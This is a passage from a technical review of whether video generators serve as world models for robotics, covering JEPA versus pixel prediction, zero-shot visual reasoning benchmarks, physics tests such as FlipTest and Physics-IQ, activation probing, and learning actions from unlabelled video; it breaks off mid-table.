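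In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) varied only the autoencoder's training target. They further trained an image generator's autoencoder on robot videos until it reached a set reconstruction error. One version learned only to reconstruct, while others also learned to predict either the next frame's pixels or its latent code, given the robot's action. They then trained the same video generator on each version's codes.

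Adding pixel prediction hardly helped. In unfamiliar robot setups, the generator's squared pixel error (multiplied by 1,000) was 33.9 with reconstruction alone, 34.2 with added pixel prediction and 29.1 with added code prediction. Code prediction reduced the error by 22.5% when the generator had only two sampling steps, but by 3% in familiar scenes with ten steps. All three autoencoders reconstructed images equally well, so these gains come from how the code arranges information. But code prediction needed about 35 times as many training steps to reach the same reconstruction quality.

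Scardecchia and Yang reduced this problem by giving the decoder an earlier frame. The decoder can copy the tablecloth from that frame, so the code only has to describe what has changed. With equal training time, this design and a prediction loss together reduced errors by 15–24% in unfamiliar scenes and at the end of long videos. The experiment supports LeCun's argument that predictability matters, but not his advice to abandon generative models, because their generator still produces pictures.

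### What robotics loses without pictures

V-JEPA 2 shows that discarding detail before anyone knows the task can hurt performance on tasks that need it. In tests by Yao, Li and colleagues, a linear probe on its features scored 24.4 on labelling every pixel in ADE20K, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2, and its error in estimating indoor depth was 0.642, compared with DINOv2's 0.372. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the labelling score to 47.8 and reduced the depth error to 0.350, but this required a new training run.

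Errors in predicted features are also hard to see. If a video generator makes a cup pass through a table, anybody can spot it. But a feature vector is a list of numbers, and engineers have to train a separate decoder to inspect it. Scardecchia and Yang cite several studies in which such decoders lost the background texture, the direction of the gripper, or the arrangement of objects. A blurred gripper in the decoded picture may therefore be a prediction error or a detail the encoder never kept.

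Majumdar, a Princeton roboticist who helped test robot policies inside Google's Veo, weighs these problems in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (2026). He favoured feature prediction until he worked with video models. He changed his mind partly because "predict future frames" is a clear task with standard measures of progress, whereas a JEPA's loss doesn't necessarily track how useful the model is. In the extreme case, collapse, the loss is perfect even though the model is worthless.

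His other technical reasons depend on having pictures. A vision-language model can watch several generated videos and reject the implausible ones. Engineers can edit a photograph to add an unfamiliar object, then see how a policy reacts in the generated scene. Most robot policies take camera images as input, so a simulator for testing them has to produce images. LeCun says in his Brown slides that world models should not be simulators or video generators, but that advice suits a robot choosing its next movement better than an engineer testing a finished policy.

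Majumdar also expects video models to benefit from commercial demand for film and social media, whatever happens in robotics. But he notes that objects in their videos duplicate, vanish or change shape, and that quality drops after 20 to 30 seconds. He expects video models to dominate robotic world models for two to three years, while most robot tasks remain short. Over about five years, he would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component, because planning over minutes or hours makes pixel detail harder to predict and less necessary. His main doubt is whether the features a JEPA learns to predict are the ones a robot needs.

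## Visual tasks that video generators solve without training for them

The argument's third premise is that engineers can reuse what a model learns from video with little further training. A language model can do many tasks, such as translating, summarising and writing code, from a user's description with no further training. Researchers call this zero-shot use. In September 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could do dozens of visual tasks zero-shot, which is some of the best evidence for the premise.

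### Answers in the form of a video

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction. The model used the picture as the first frame of an eight-second video that was meant to show the answer. For a maze, they supplied a drawing and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green circle.

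They analysed 18,384 videos. For each of 62 tasks, they made 12 videos and judged by eye how many were correct. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Correct videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 12 |
| Turn a photograph into an outline drawing | 11 |
| Complete a 4 × 4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 7 |
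| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 4 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to the cheese | 2 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

The team also measured seven tasks more systematically, in most cases making ten videos per image and counting the best one:

- **Edge detection.** Veo 3 scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means finding every edge and adding none. A specialised model scores 0.90. Some of Veo 3's "errors" were real edges, such as foliage, that the human annotators had left out.
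- **Segmentation.** This means marking the exact area of each object. On 50 easy photographs, the overlap between marked and true areas averaged 0.74, about the same as for Google's image generator Nano Banana (0.73).
- **Mazes.** Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid within ten attempts. Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%.
- **Symmetry.** The model had to complete a pattern of coloured cells as a mirror image. With the best of ten prompts, Veo 3 succeeded on 68% of random patterns and 48% of familiar shapes in a single attempt. With the worst prompts, it succeeded on 4% and 8%.

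A score from ten attempts can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. A success rate of 14% per attempt is enough to solve 78% of equally difficult mazes, and 1.5% is enough for Veo 2's result. If some mazes are harder than others, the average rate per attempt must be higher. In another task, where Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a photograph, it got the number of animals right within ten attempts for up to 93% of photographs. But there were only nine possible numbers, so random guessing would reach 69%.

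Ten attempts are useful only if the user can tell which one is right. A simple program can check whether the circle crossed a wall, but picking the best of ten edge drawings, as the team did, requires having the correct drawing, which a user wouldn't have.

Wiedemer and colleagues propose that Veo 3 solves puzzles step by step as the video progresses, which they call chain-of-frames after chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each frame would move the circle a little further, building on the frame before. Their comparison with Nano Banana, which draws the whole path in one picture, gives this mixed support. Nano Banana did at least as well as Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones.

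### The language model that rewrites prompts

The interface the team used also contains a language model that rewrites each prompt before the generator receives it. If the language model solves the puzzle and puts the solution in the prompt, the generator only has to illustrate it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku.

To test the explanation, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images. It couldn't reliably solve the robot navigation, maze or symmetry tasks, so a rewriter of similar ability probably didn't solve them either. They report no such check for the other tasks. Edge detection hardly needs one, because a few sentences can't specify where thousands of edge pixels belong. But the rewriter might have solved some visual analogies, since "the object turns blue" can be a complete answer. Veo 3 could complete analogies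 about colour and size, but did worse than chance on those about reflection and rotation.

Wan 2.5, another video generator, lets users switch its rewriter off. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that Wan 2.5 lost almost all its ability to solve problems posed in text when the rewriter was off. The same study examined 115 text problems that Sora 2 had answered correctly and found that the videos rarely showed a coherent solution process. It suggests that Sora 2's answers also came from a rewriter, although that one could not be switched off.

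A video generator can fail a task because it didn't find the solution or because it couldn't draw it. In *RULER-Bench* (2025), a language model added the expected outcome to each prompt. This substantially improved the videos from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, but both generators still struggled to follow the rules of the tasks.

### Whether the tasks were new to the model

Wiedemer and colleagues write that video models are not explicitly trained for any of the perceptual tasks except removing noise. The training videos may still have contained examples, because people post maze animations, restored photographs and puzzle solutions online, and outsiders can't search Veo 3's training data for them. Segmentation worked better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and the researchers suspect this may be because green screens are common in video.

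Veo 3 can't have memorised the answers to the random mazes and patterns, because the team generated them for the study. With the best prompt, it even did better on random patterns than on letters and hearts. It may still have learned the general procedure from many similar videos. That would weaken the claim that it reasons about unfamiliar problems, but it would barely affect the third premise, which only requires that knowledge from video be reusable, much as language models reuse what they learned from translations in their pre-training data.

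But it would make success depend on what people film. Veo 3 failed to colour a scene by distance using a given colour scale, find a word in a grid of letters, and solve a set of linear equations on a blackboard.

### Broader tests

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 and five other generators on MME-CoF, a different set of problems with 59 prompts in 12 categories. Each generator made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated them from 0 to 4. Sora 2 averaged 1.72 and Veo 3 1.45. Veo 3 did best on spatial relations in real scenes (2.10) and counting (1.84), and worst on medical images (0.30) and on tables and charts (0.96). Sora 2 did best on physics (2.13) and worst on finding visual details (1.14).

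The team concluded that the models handle short, simple movements but are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Even these low averages overstate how well the models reason, because the rating's five criteria include how steady the picture is. On following the instruction, Sora 2 scored 0.59 and Veo 3 scored 0.54. Kling, the weakest generator, averaged 0.64 almost entirely because its pictures were stable. The successor paper, *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), separates reasoning from picture quality.

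AI judges are also inconsistent. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had six of them rate the same videos twice, and 55% to 93% of the scores changed, depending on the judge. MME-CoF has about five prompts per category, so small differences between generators mean little.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) scores videos with programs instead. It has 150 types of computer-generated task, and its benchmark uses 100 of them, with five examples each. In one, a dot has to fetch a key in a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. The program gives 30% of the marks for moving through the maze, 35% for collecting the key, 25% for reaching the right door and 10% for doing these things in order. A video can therefore earn a moderate score without solving the task.

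People scored 0.974 overall, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. Wan2.2, an open generator, scored 0.371 before training on 500,000 clips from the suite and 0.685 after. The next table covers only the 50 task types not included in that training.

| | People | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2 | Wan2.2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction (finding a rule) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
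| Knowledge (physics, symbols) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Perception (shape, colour) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Spatiality (places, routes) | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Transformation (rotating, moving) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

### The best scores of 2026

Xu and colleagues later extended the suite to 300 task types. Many of these are harder, so scores on the new benchmark are lower and aren't comparable with those above. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) then gave the same pictures and prompts to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents had to write a program that draws the answer video, without using any image or video generator.

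| System | Trained on the suite's tasks? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra, writing code | no | 0.923 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1, writing code | no | 0.894 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | yes | 0.670 |
| Nano Banana Pro (images) | no | 0.564 |
| Seedance 2.0 (video) | no | 0.499 |
| Kling 3.0 (video) | no | 0.392 |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | no | 0.309 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | no | 0.182 |

Two comparisons in the table weaken the case for video in particular. The best untrained image generator beat the best untrained video generator, so a model can do many of these tasks without having learned motion. The coding agents scored far above both. Their lead over the trained video model was largest in perception, where a program can measure shapes and colours exactly, and smallest in transformation, where Codex scored 0.908 and the video model 0.840. Seedance 2.0 also clearly beat Nano Banana Pro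 on transformation tasks, where one would expect knowledge from video to help.

Luo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks whose answer can be computed from the first frame and the prompt. A short program can draw a route through a maze, but it can hardly draw how a towel folds, so the benchmark leaves out much of the knowledge that advocates hope to get from video.

### How much further training helps

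Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, so its zero-shot scores would understate what it can do. Training Wan2.2 raised its average score on unfamiliar task types from 0.329 to 0.610, which supports this view. The training helped partly by improving the generator's control over the picture. Before training, Wan2.2 often changed the background or the objects while carrying out an instruction. Afterwards, it could delete a marked symbol and leave everything else unchanged, in a type of task it had not been trained on.

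But half a million clips is a lot of further training, and adding more clips of the same kind stopped helping. The average score on unfamiliar tasks had already reached 0.611 after 200,000 clips. Xu and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, but their trained Wan2.2 still scored lower on unfamiliar types (0.532) than on familiar ones (0.808).

Image generators provide better evidence that a little training can be enough. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Nano Banana Pro lightly trained to give its answers as coloured images. It beat two specialised models, SAM 3 at segmentation and Depth Anything 3 at estimating distances in metres, and still generated and edited pictures about as well as the original. Veo 3 had failed at a similar distance task when given only a prompt. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) applied the approach to publicly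 available image generators and got competitive results, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's model. Neither result shows that a generator has learned how things move.

### How a solution forms during generation

Video generators usually remove noise from all frames together, so it is doubtful that they solve a maze frame by frame. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's estimate of the finished video into pictures at each denoising step. In a maze, the early estimates showed several faint routes at once, and all but one disappeared over later steps. The researchers found overlapping candidates like these in 72% of 200 examples and concluded that the model works toward a solution over successive denoising steps rather than successive frames.

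They also disturbed the process by replacing frames with noise. Replacing every frame at a single step lowered the trained Wan2.2's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step lowered it much less. This fits their account, but the first disturbance is also more severe. It erases all the progress made so far, while the second leaves neighbouring frames from which the model can restore the missing one.

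The faint routes may also have a simpler explanation, which is that they are averages, like the blurred ball. A generator that assigns similar probability to two routes would show both even if it isn't comparing them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates make sense as solutions, unlike ordinary blur, and are more common in the generator trained on reasoning tasks. The first point doesn't rule out averaging, because an average of two sensible routes would also look sensible.

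The study's more direct evidence comes from exchanging activations between two runs of the model. When the model had to pick out an object, replacing the activations of just one middle layer switched its choice to the other object. Averaging middle-layer activations from three runs at the first denoising step also raised the benchmark score from 0.685 to 0.716. These layers evidently help determine the answer, although picking out an object is much simpler than planning a route. The study used open generators, and Veo 3 may work differently.

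Xu and colleagues found that, on their tasks, a sequence of intermediate images contributed more to SenseNova-U1's performance than intermediate text did. The model, which produces text and images in turn, scored 0.638 after training on these tasks. Removing its intermediate text reduced the score to 0.533, and removing its intermediate images reduced it to 0.099. The sudden removal could itself have disrupted the model, so they also trained new versions. One trained with meaningless text scored 0.629, and one trained with a single image instead of a sequence scored 0.527.

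### Drawing a solution and carrying it out

The video model Veo 3 can outline objects, mirror patterns and find short routes, all with the same weights. That is a wider range of tasks than a probe trained for a single property can cover. But the model is unreliable at them, and success in a video doesn't transfer directly to an agent.

A generator can alter the scene to reach the required ending. In one task from Wiedemer and colleagues, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only one. Guo and colleagues saw Veo 3 produce a new cucumber instead of moving the one in the picture. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* reports "correct answer, wrong method" cases, in which the right piece ends up in a gap after a search that only looks like trial and error. A robot can't reach a result in these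 ways, because its movements have to bring it about.

The video also contains no motor commands. The circle's path is the whole solution to a maze, but a video of robot hands opening a jar does not specify how hard the fingers press or which joint movements produce the grip. Wiedemer and colleagues note that they tested no robots.

Acting is more forgiving than generating a video in one respect, because a robot that replans after each short movement, as in the V-JEPA 2 experiments, can correct some of its errors. A maze video fails if the circle crosses a wall at any point in eight seconds.

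## Whether video generators track physical state

The argument's second premise is that video prediction teaches a generator the hidden state of a scene. If so, the generator's predictions should depend on that state. Researchers test this by checking whether its videos look physically plausible, whether they match what really happened, and whether the predicted outcome changes exactly when its cause changes. Current generators often produce plausible videos, but they match real events much less often and rarely change the outcome at the right point. Their internal activations still contain a good deal of information about position, speed and gravity.

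### Plausible videos with the wrong outcome

Suppose a 20 cm box sits at the edge of a table. It stays put if its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge and falls if its centre of mass is 2.9 cm beyond it. A generator that shows the box staying put in both cases gets the second case wrong, even though both videos look realistic.

Plausibility tests can miss this error because they score each video on its own. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't break. Objects must not start moving without a force, change shape or mass for no reason, pass through each other, or float, and liquids must flow naturally. A judge would have to measure the overhang to notice that the second box should have fallen.

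Comparing the generated video with a recording of the real event would expose the mistake. But a generator that always shows boxes staying put will match the recording whenever the real box stays. To test whether the generator uses the box's position, a researcher has to change the position and see whether the generated outcome changes too.

Text prompts make the results harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene, or only because the prompt mentioned the fall.

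### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulations simple enough to measure exactly: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to produce the rest. The team then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

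Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the predictions were almost perfect. For the ball at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produced. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a network with 90 million parameters, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

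This result is a problem for Gu's argument from Solomonoff induction, in which good prediction means finding the shortest program that generates the data. The shortest program for this ball moves it the same distance in every frame and works at any speed. The networks learned something that worked only for speeds like those in their training data.

Kang and colleagues think the networks match each new case to the most similar training case. When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the familiar speeds. Networks trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares straight after the supplied frames, and they turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests, although no object in the training videos changed shape.

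Performance was better on new combinations of familiar objects. The team simulated scenes in which a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars and jars, fell and collided. People judged 67% of the generated videos of unfamiliar combinations to be physically abnormal when training covered 6 of the 70 possible combinations, but only 10% when it covered 60.

These networks were small and were trained only on simple shapes, so the experiment can't show how a generator trained on internet video behaves. But it shows that a network can reach very low prediction error within its training range without learning a general law.

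### Comparisons with real recordings

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) compares generated videos with real ones. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 filmed scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines pixel error with measures of where, when and how much the picture changes. The team filmed every scenario twice and defined a score of 100 as the level of agreement between the two recordings, so a model doesn't lose points for natural variation.

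The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. A multimodal language model that had to pick the generated video from each pair of real and generated videos was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sora's score is partly unfair because it lost marks for often cutting to a new camera angle.

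Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score across the eight models. With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been significant, so a moderate correlation remains possible. But *K2V* (2026) reports that realism and physics scores were also largely uncorrelated on a later version of the benchmark.

That version, *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), has better prompts, removes false signs of motion and combines the scores differently, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. In November 2026, the best scores were 55.0 for K2V, 51.1 for the largest FLUX 3 model and 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro. K2V leaves much of the scene tracking to a planner, which decides what the scene looks like at chosen moments. Its video generator, Wan2.2, only fills in the motion between them.

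Matching a longer event requires the model to carry the state from one stage to the next. Suppose a block slides without friction down a ramp of height $h$ and leaves a table of height $H$ horizontally. Its speed at the bottom of the ramp is $\sqrt{2gh}$ and its fall takes $\sqrt{2H/g}$, so it lands at a distance of

$$d=\sqrt{2gh}\,\sqrt{2H/g}=2\sqrt{hH}$$

from the table. With $h=0.2$ m and $H=0.8$ m, that is 0.8 m. A generator might show a believable slide followed by a believable fall but give the block half the right speed as it leaves the table. The block would then land at 0.4 m, and no single moment of the video would look wrong.

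*Apple-π* (2026) includes such sequences among its 400 mechanics cases. The first frame is labelled with the masses, speeds and angles. Models must first reproduce these quantities and identify the objects, then choose the right formula and predict the scene at a given time, and finally generate the whole motion. Seedance 2.0, the best of five video generators, averaged 0.473 out of 1 overall, but only 0.315 for generating the motion. It scored 0.389 on cases that combine laws and between 0.450 and 0.510 on the three groups of single-law cases.

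Not every model shows the drop for combined laws. The version of Wan2.2 trained on the video reasoning suite scored 0.387 on them, higher than on two of its three single-law groups. The overall averages also depend on skills other than physics, because many answers must appear as text or isolated objects on a white background. This partly explains why two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, averaged about 0.70. They scored about 0.41 on motion, where they only had to draw a few still frames.

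### Nearly identical frames with opposite futures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the strictest test, a benchmark called FlipTest. It uses events that depend on a margin $m$, such as how far a box's centre of mass lies beyond the table edge. The box falls if $m$ is positive and stays if it is negative. Each pair consists of two frames that are the same except for their margins, which are $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. There are 300 pairs from 25 tasks, half of them simulated and half showing real scenes. The tasks include seesaws, dominoes, stacks of books, and balls that may or may not fit through a pipe.

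Each of 11 video models received a frame and a prompt that named both possible outcomes, and generated one video. Two AI judges then identified the outcome without knowing which was correct. A model solved a pair only if both judges saw the right outcome in both videos.

Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% (31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones), and the other ten solved between 5.7% and 14.3%.

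If a model shows a fall with probability $p$ whatever the frame contains, the probability that it solves a pair, by showing the first box staying and the second falling, is $p(1-p)$. This is 25% if $p$ is one half, 9% if $p$ is 0.9, and zero if the model always shows a fall, because it then gets exactly one frame of every pair wrong. A model can therefore score below the 25% expected from guessing because it shows the same outcome for both frames, so a score that low doesn't mean that it has the physics backwards.

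A model that ignored the margin would also swap the two outcomes as often as it solved a pair, since both have probability $p(1-p)$. Adding up the results that Luo and colleagues list for the 11 models provides a check on this.

| Result | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome for both frames | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both frames | 857 | 912 |
| Outcomes the wrong way round | 42 | 55 |
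| Unclear video, or judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |

On simulated pairs, the models predicted the correct outcomes only slightly more often than the reversed ones, so there is little sign that the margin influenced them. On real pairs, they predicted the correct outcomes more than five times as often as the reversed ones, which the headline figure of 18.3% does not show. They evidently respond to something in the real scenes, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it is familiar visual cues, such as a cup that clearly hangs over an edge. Average success ranged from 52.7% on whether one cup would nest inside another to 4.5% on whether an object at a table edge would fall.

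A model could also solve a pair by luck if its predicted outcome changes whenever the picture does. Luo and colleagues therefore made groups of four simulated frames with margins of $-3\delta$, $-\delta$, $+\delta$ and $+3\delta$. The object moves the same distance from each frame to the next, but only the middle step changes the true outcome. They defined selectivity as the rate at which the predicted outcome changes at the middle step minus the rate at the other two. It ranged from −0.07 to +0.07 across the video models, and no value differed significantly from zero.

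They then varied each scene across 30 margins, from clearly stable to clearly unstable, and tested three of the video models on the results. The share of videos showing the event was at most 0.06 higher on the side of the boundary where it should happen than on the other side. The models usually repeated one outcome for each task, even far from the boundary.

Using a single video per frame is a limited problem. A model that showed a fall 70% of the time on one side of the boundary and 30% on the other would still solve 49% of pairs and produce a clear slope across hundreds of frames. However, one video is not enough to measure a model's probabilities for a particular frame, and a model that is rightly unsure near the boundary will sometimes produce the wrong outcome.

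Another weakness of the real scenes is that only 59 of their 300 frames come from filmed events. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic images. The team determined their correct outcomes from how it made them, so no recording confirms those outcomes. The AI judges are also imperfect. One judge's judgments matched people's on 79% of 600 videos.

### Finding the outcome and drawing it

Luo and colleagues gave the same frames to other kinds of AI to test whether the pictures contained enough information to determine the outcome. In some of Kang and colleagues' simulations, they did not, because a ball and a gap differed by only about a pixel. In Luo and colleagues' test, the vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in text, solved 87.3% of the real pairs. In the four-frame groups, the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others,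 a selectivity of 0.46.

The vision-language models were less accurate near the boundary. Gemini 4 Argon was right on 74.2% of all frames with graded margins but on only 38% of those nearest the boundary. When it could write programs to measure the image, it was right on more than 99% of the frames and solved 93.3% of the real pairs. This high agreement with the labels suggests that bad edits or wrong labels explain few of the video models' failures.

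Another version of the agent measured the scene and then rebuilt it in a physics simulator. Running the simulator changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases, so measuring the scene is nearly the whole problem in these tasks. The comparison shows that the frames contain the answer, but it doesn't show which kind of training teaches more physics, because the agents had a large time advantage, typically spending about ten minutes on each frame.

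To test whether the video models could draw the right outcome, the team stated it in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7% of pairs, up from 18.3%, and every other model also improved. Part of Gemini's increase comes from using one judge instead of two, but that switch had changed its score on real pairs by only about 3 points. The main difficulty is therefore working out from the frame which outcome will follow, although the best model still drew more than a quarter of the pairs incorrectly when given the outcome.

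Poor visual perception alone does not explain these failures. In one of the box pairs, the box moves by 5.8 cm, more than a quarter of its width. None of the 11 models solved that pair, although the prompt mentioned that the result depended on the overhang.

### Accidents that turn into routine actions

FlipTest mostly uses rigid objects in a single still frame. In *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues report a similar failure in videos of people. They collected 1,487 clips of accidents and cooking mistakes, cut each at the point where the accident had become unavoidable, and had a generator continue it. One clip shows a child running along a pavement and starting to stumble.

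People reviewed videos from four generators for part of the collection. When the generators were given no hint about the accident, their videos showed the same event as the real ones in 6.8% to 14.0% of the clips that reviewers could judge. The generators tended to return to routine activity, so a person about to fall would carry on as normal.

The team then gave a multimodal language model the same opening frames, had it write a warning of what was about to go wrong, and added the warning to the generators' prompt. The share of matching events rose from 14.0% to 62.2% for Wan 2.7, and to 19.4%, 16.2% and 9.3% for the other three. As in FlipTest, the generators did better when the prompt described what to show, though only Wan 2.7 improved by a large margin. The warning here was another model's forecast, whereas Luo and colleagues had written the true outcome into the prompt.

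The size of that improvement is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 46% to 78%, and an AI judge found a match in only 13.2% of the videos, although this judge generally agreed poorly with people. Peddi and colleagues also had the whole clip available when they chose where to cut it, and an accident that looks unavoidable in hindsight may be hard to foresee. Cosmos3-Super was further handicapped because it could use only the last fifth of a second before the cut.

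The rarity of falls can't fully explain the unprompted results. Most people who run along a pavement don't fall, so it is reasonable to predict that they will keep running if there is no sign of trouble. But once a child has started to stumble, a good predictor should revise that prediction.

### Physical quantities in the activations

A generator could make these mistakes because it lacks information about the physical state or because it fails to use that information. Most generators have no separate variable for the state. Wang and colleagues explain that these generators work directly from the frames so far. Probes can test whether the generators' activations contain information about the state anyway.

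In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards on clips of possible and impossible events, from the finished clip towards noise. They trained linear probes on the generators' activations to tell the two kinds of clip apart. The probes were 81.27% accurate for a small version of Wan, compared with 71.36% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the latent codes were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so the generator itself must make the information readable. Other probes recovered a ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88.

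In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found that probes could also recover momentum and the strength of gravity. They added noise to simulated videos, passed them through three larger generators and probed the activations. The information was concentrated around the moving object, and probing 1–2% of the positions gave better results than probing the whole frame. Even at a noise level where a probe on the input found nothing, a probe on the activations could recover a rolling ball's speed.

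*RigidBench* (2026) reports weaker results for Wan. Its probes recovered positions and contacts easily, but velocity and orientation only weakly. The two studies used different scenes and ways of reading the activations, so their disagreement about velocity remains unresolved.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) stresses that a probe shows only that a quantity can be read from a generator's activations, not that the generator uses it. Two experiments provide evidence of use. *RigidBench* removed the directions in Wan's activations that encoded position, which raised the model's loss far more than removing other directions did. Kneifl and colleagues added to the activations the direction that encoded which way a ball rolled, and the ball in the generated video changed course.

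These results conflict less with FlipTest than they seem to. In the experiments by Esmati and colleagues and by Kneifl and colleagues, the generator processed a complete clip that already showed the event, partly hidden by noise. A single frame can't show how fast a ball is rolling, so the generator must have extracted the speed from the noisy later frames. Recognising motion in a noisy video is easier than predicting it from one clean frame.

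Kneifl and colleagues could partly read a ball's speed after a collision from the activations for frames before the collision. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because every part of the network can use information from the entire clip, including the noisy frames after the collision.

One explanation for these results is that a generator represents motion well once motion has started to form in the noise, but the overhang has little influence on which motion forms. A more direct test would probe for the overhang while a generator produces its own video from a FlipTest frame. If the probe could detect the overhang, the generator would have the necessary information but not be using it. If it couldn't, the second premise would fail at an earlier stage, because training would not have taught the network to extract a fact that determines what happens next.

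### Larger models and rarer events

Motamed and colleagues expected larger and more varied collections of video to improve models' grasp of physics, because better physical knowledge should help a model predict video, much as grammar helps a language model predict text. Their benchmark can't show whether they were right. Its scores have risen since 2025, but the scoring has changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise is real progress.

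On FlipTest, Cosmos3-Nano solved 10.7% of pairs and Cosmos3-Super, a larger model from the same family, solved 13.7%. All of the improvement came from real scenes, where the number of solved pairs rose from 24 to 33, while both models solved 8 of the 150 simulated pairs. Larger models may therefore get better at recognising familiar situations without becoming more sensitive to the margin. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a much larger one could behave differently.

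Wan2.2 solved 14.0% of pairs overall, both with and without extra training on visual reasoning. On *Apple-π*, the same training raised its score for copying the written quantities from 0.645 to 0.923, but its score for generating the motion rose only from 0.149 to 0.201.

The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than the size of the network. When shown unfamiliar combinations of objects, their larger network produced abnormal videos 10% of the time, compared with 24% for a smaller one trained on the same data. But training on 60 combinations instead of 6 made a greater difference. Neither a larger network nor more videos of the same kind fixed the errors at speeds outside the training range.

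There is a good theoretical reason to train on rarer events. In ordinary video, few boxes sit within a few centimetres of tipping over, so measuring overhangs hardly lowers the average loss. In a training set made of matched pairs, half the boxes fall, and ignoring the overhang adds one bit per clip to a network's loss. Luo and colleagues propose training on such pairs but have not tried it. The experiments with rolling balls give reason for caution, since a network might learn when a box on a table will fall and still fail to predict when a ladder against a wall will.

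Luo and colleagues also propose an agent that would measure the scene, call a physics simulator when necessary, and pass the predicted movement to a video model to draw. K2V's high score suggests that some division of this kind can work. Dividing the work this way would give up the second premise for these cases, because the knowledge of what happens next would come from the agent and the simulator instead of from video prediction.

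## Learning about actions from video that does not record them

The argument's fourth premise is that engineers can link what a model learns from video to an agent's own actions with little effort. This is difficult because most video has no action labels, which are records of the commands or movements that people carried out during the recording. A dashcam video shows a car slowing down, but not when or how hard the driver pressed the brake. Researchers mainly either train a network on a small labelled sample to infer the missing actions or have a network learn its own codes for whatever changes between frames. But even a perfect record of what people did doesn't show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

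### Watching and intervening

Suppose we have 1,000 dashcam clips of cars approaching a green traffic light, and the light turns red in 300 of them. Drivers who notice the amber light start braking before the red appears, but the camera is too coarse to show the amber.

| | Light turns red | Light stays green |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 270 | 70 |
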